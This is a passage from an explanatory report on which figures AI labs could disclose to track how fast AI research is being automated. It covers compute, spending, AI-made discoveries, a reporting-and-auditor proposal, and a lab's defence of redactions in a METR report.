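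Cunningham and colleagues include a wish list of figures that they think labs could share safely. The most useful for the calibration are:

- **Growth in efficiency.** Labs could publish the training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training. Measurements at several scales would show whether better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does.
- **Research inputs.** Labs could give yearly spending on researchers, engineers, experimental compute and compute for running agents. Total research spending would also help, if they adjusted it for changes in wages and the price of chips.
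- **AI's effect on people.** A lab could randomly give similar teams models with different index scores and measure how much research they complete. This would estimate the response to an extra point directly, which a comparison between using AI and using none can't do.
- **AI's own discoveries.** Labs could record what share of technical advances came from AI, and how far agents, people and mixed teams get on real training problems at different budgets.
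- **Weaknesses.** Open-ended interviews with staff could show whether agents fail mainly at choosing ideas or at carrying them out.

Some of these figures would also help regulators. InfoCom describes a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, writing in a personal capacity. The proposal would require labs to report how much of their research is automated, how fast it is progressing and how they divide their research spending. It would also place auditors inside the companies.

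Labs have a reason to withhold some data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. His objection applies less to growth rates and shares of spending than to the methods behind them. For example, a lab could disclose that its spending on agents had risen from 5 to 20 per cent of its research budget without revealing any improvements the agents had found.
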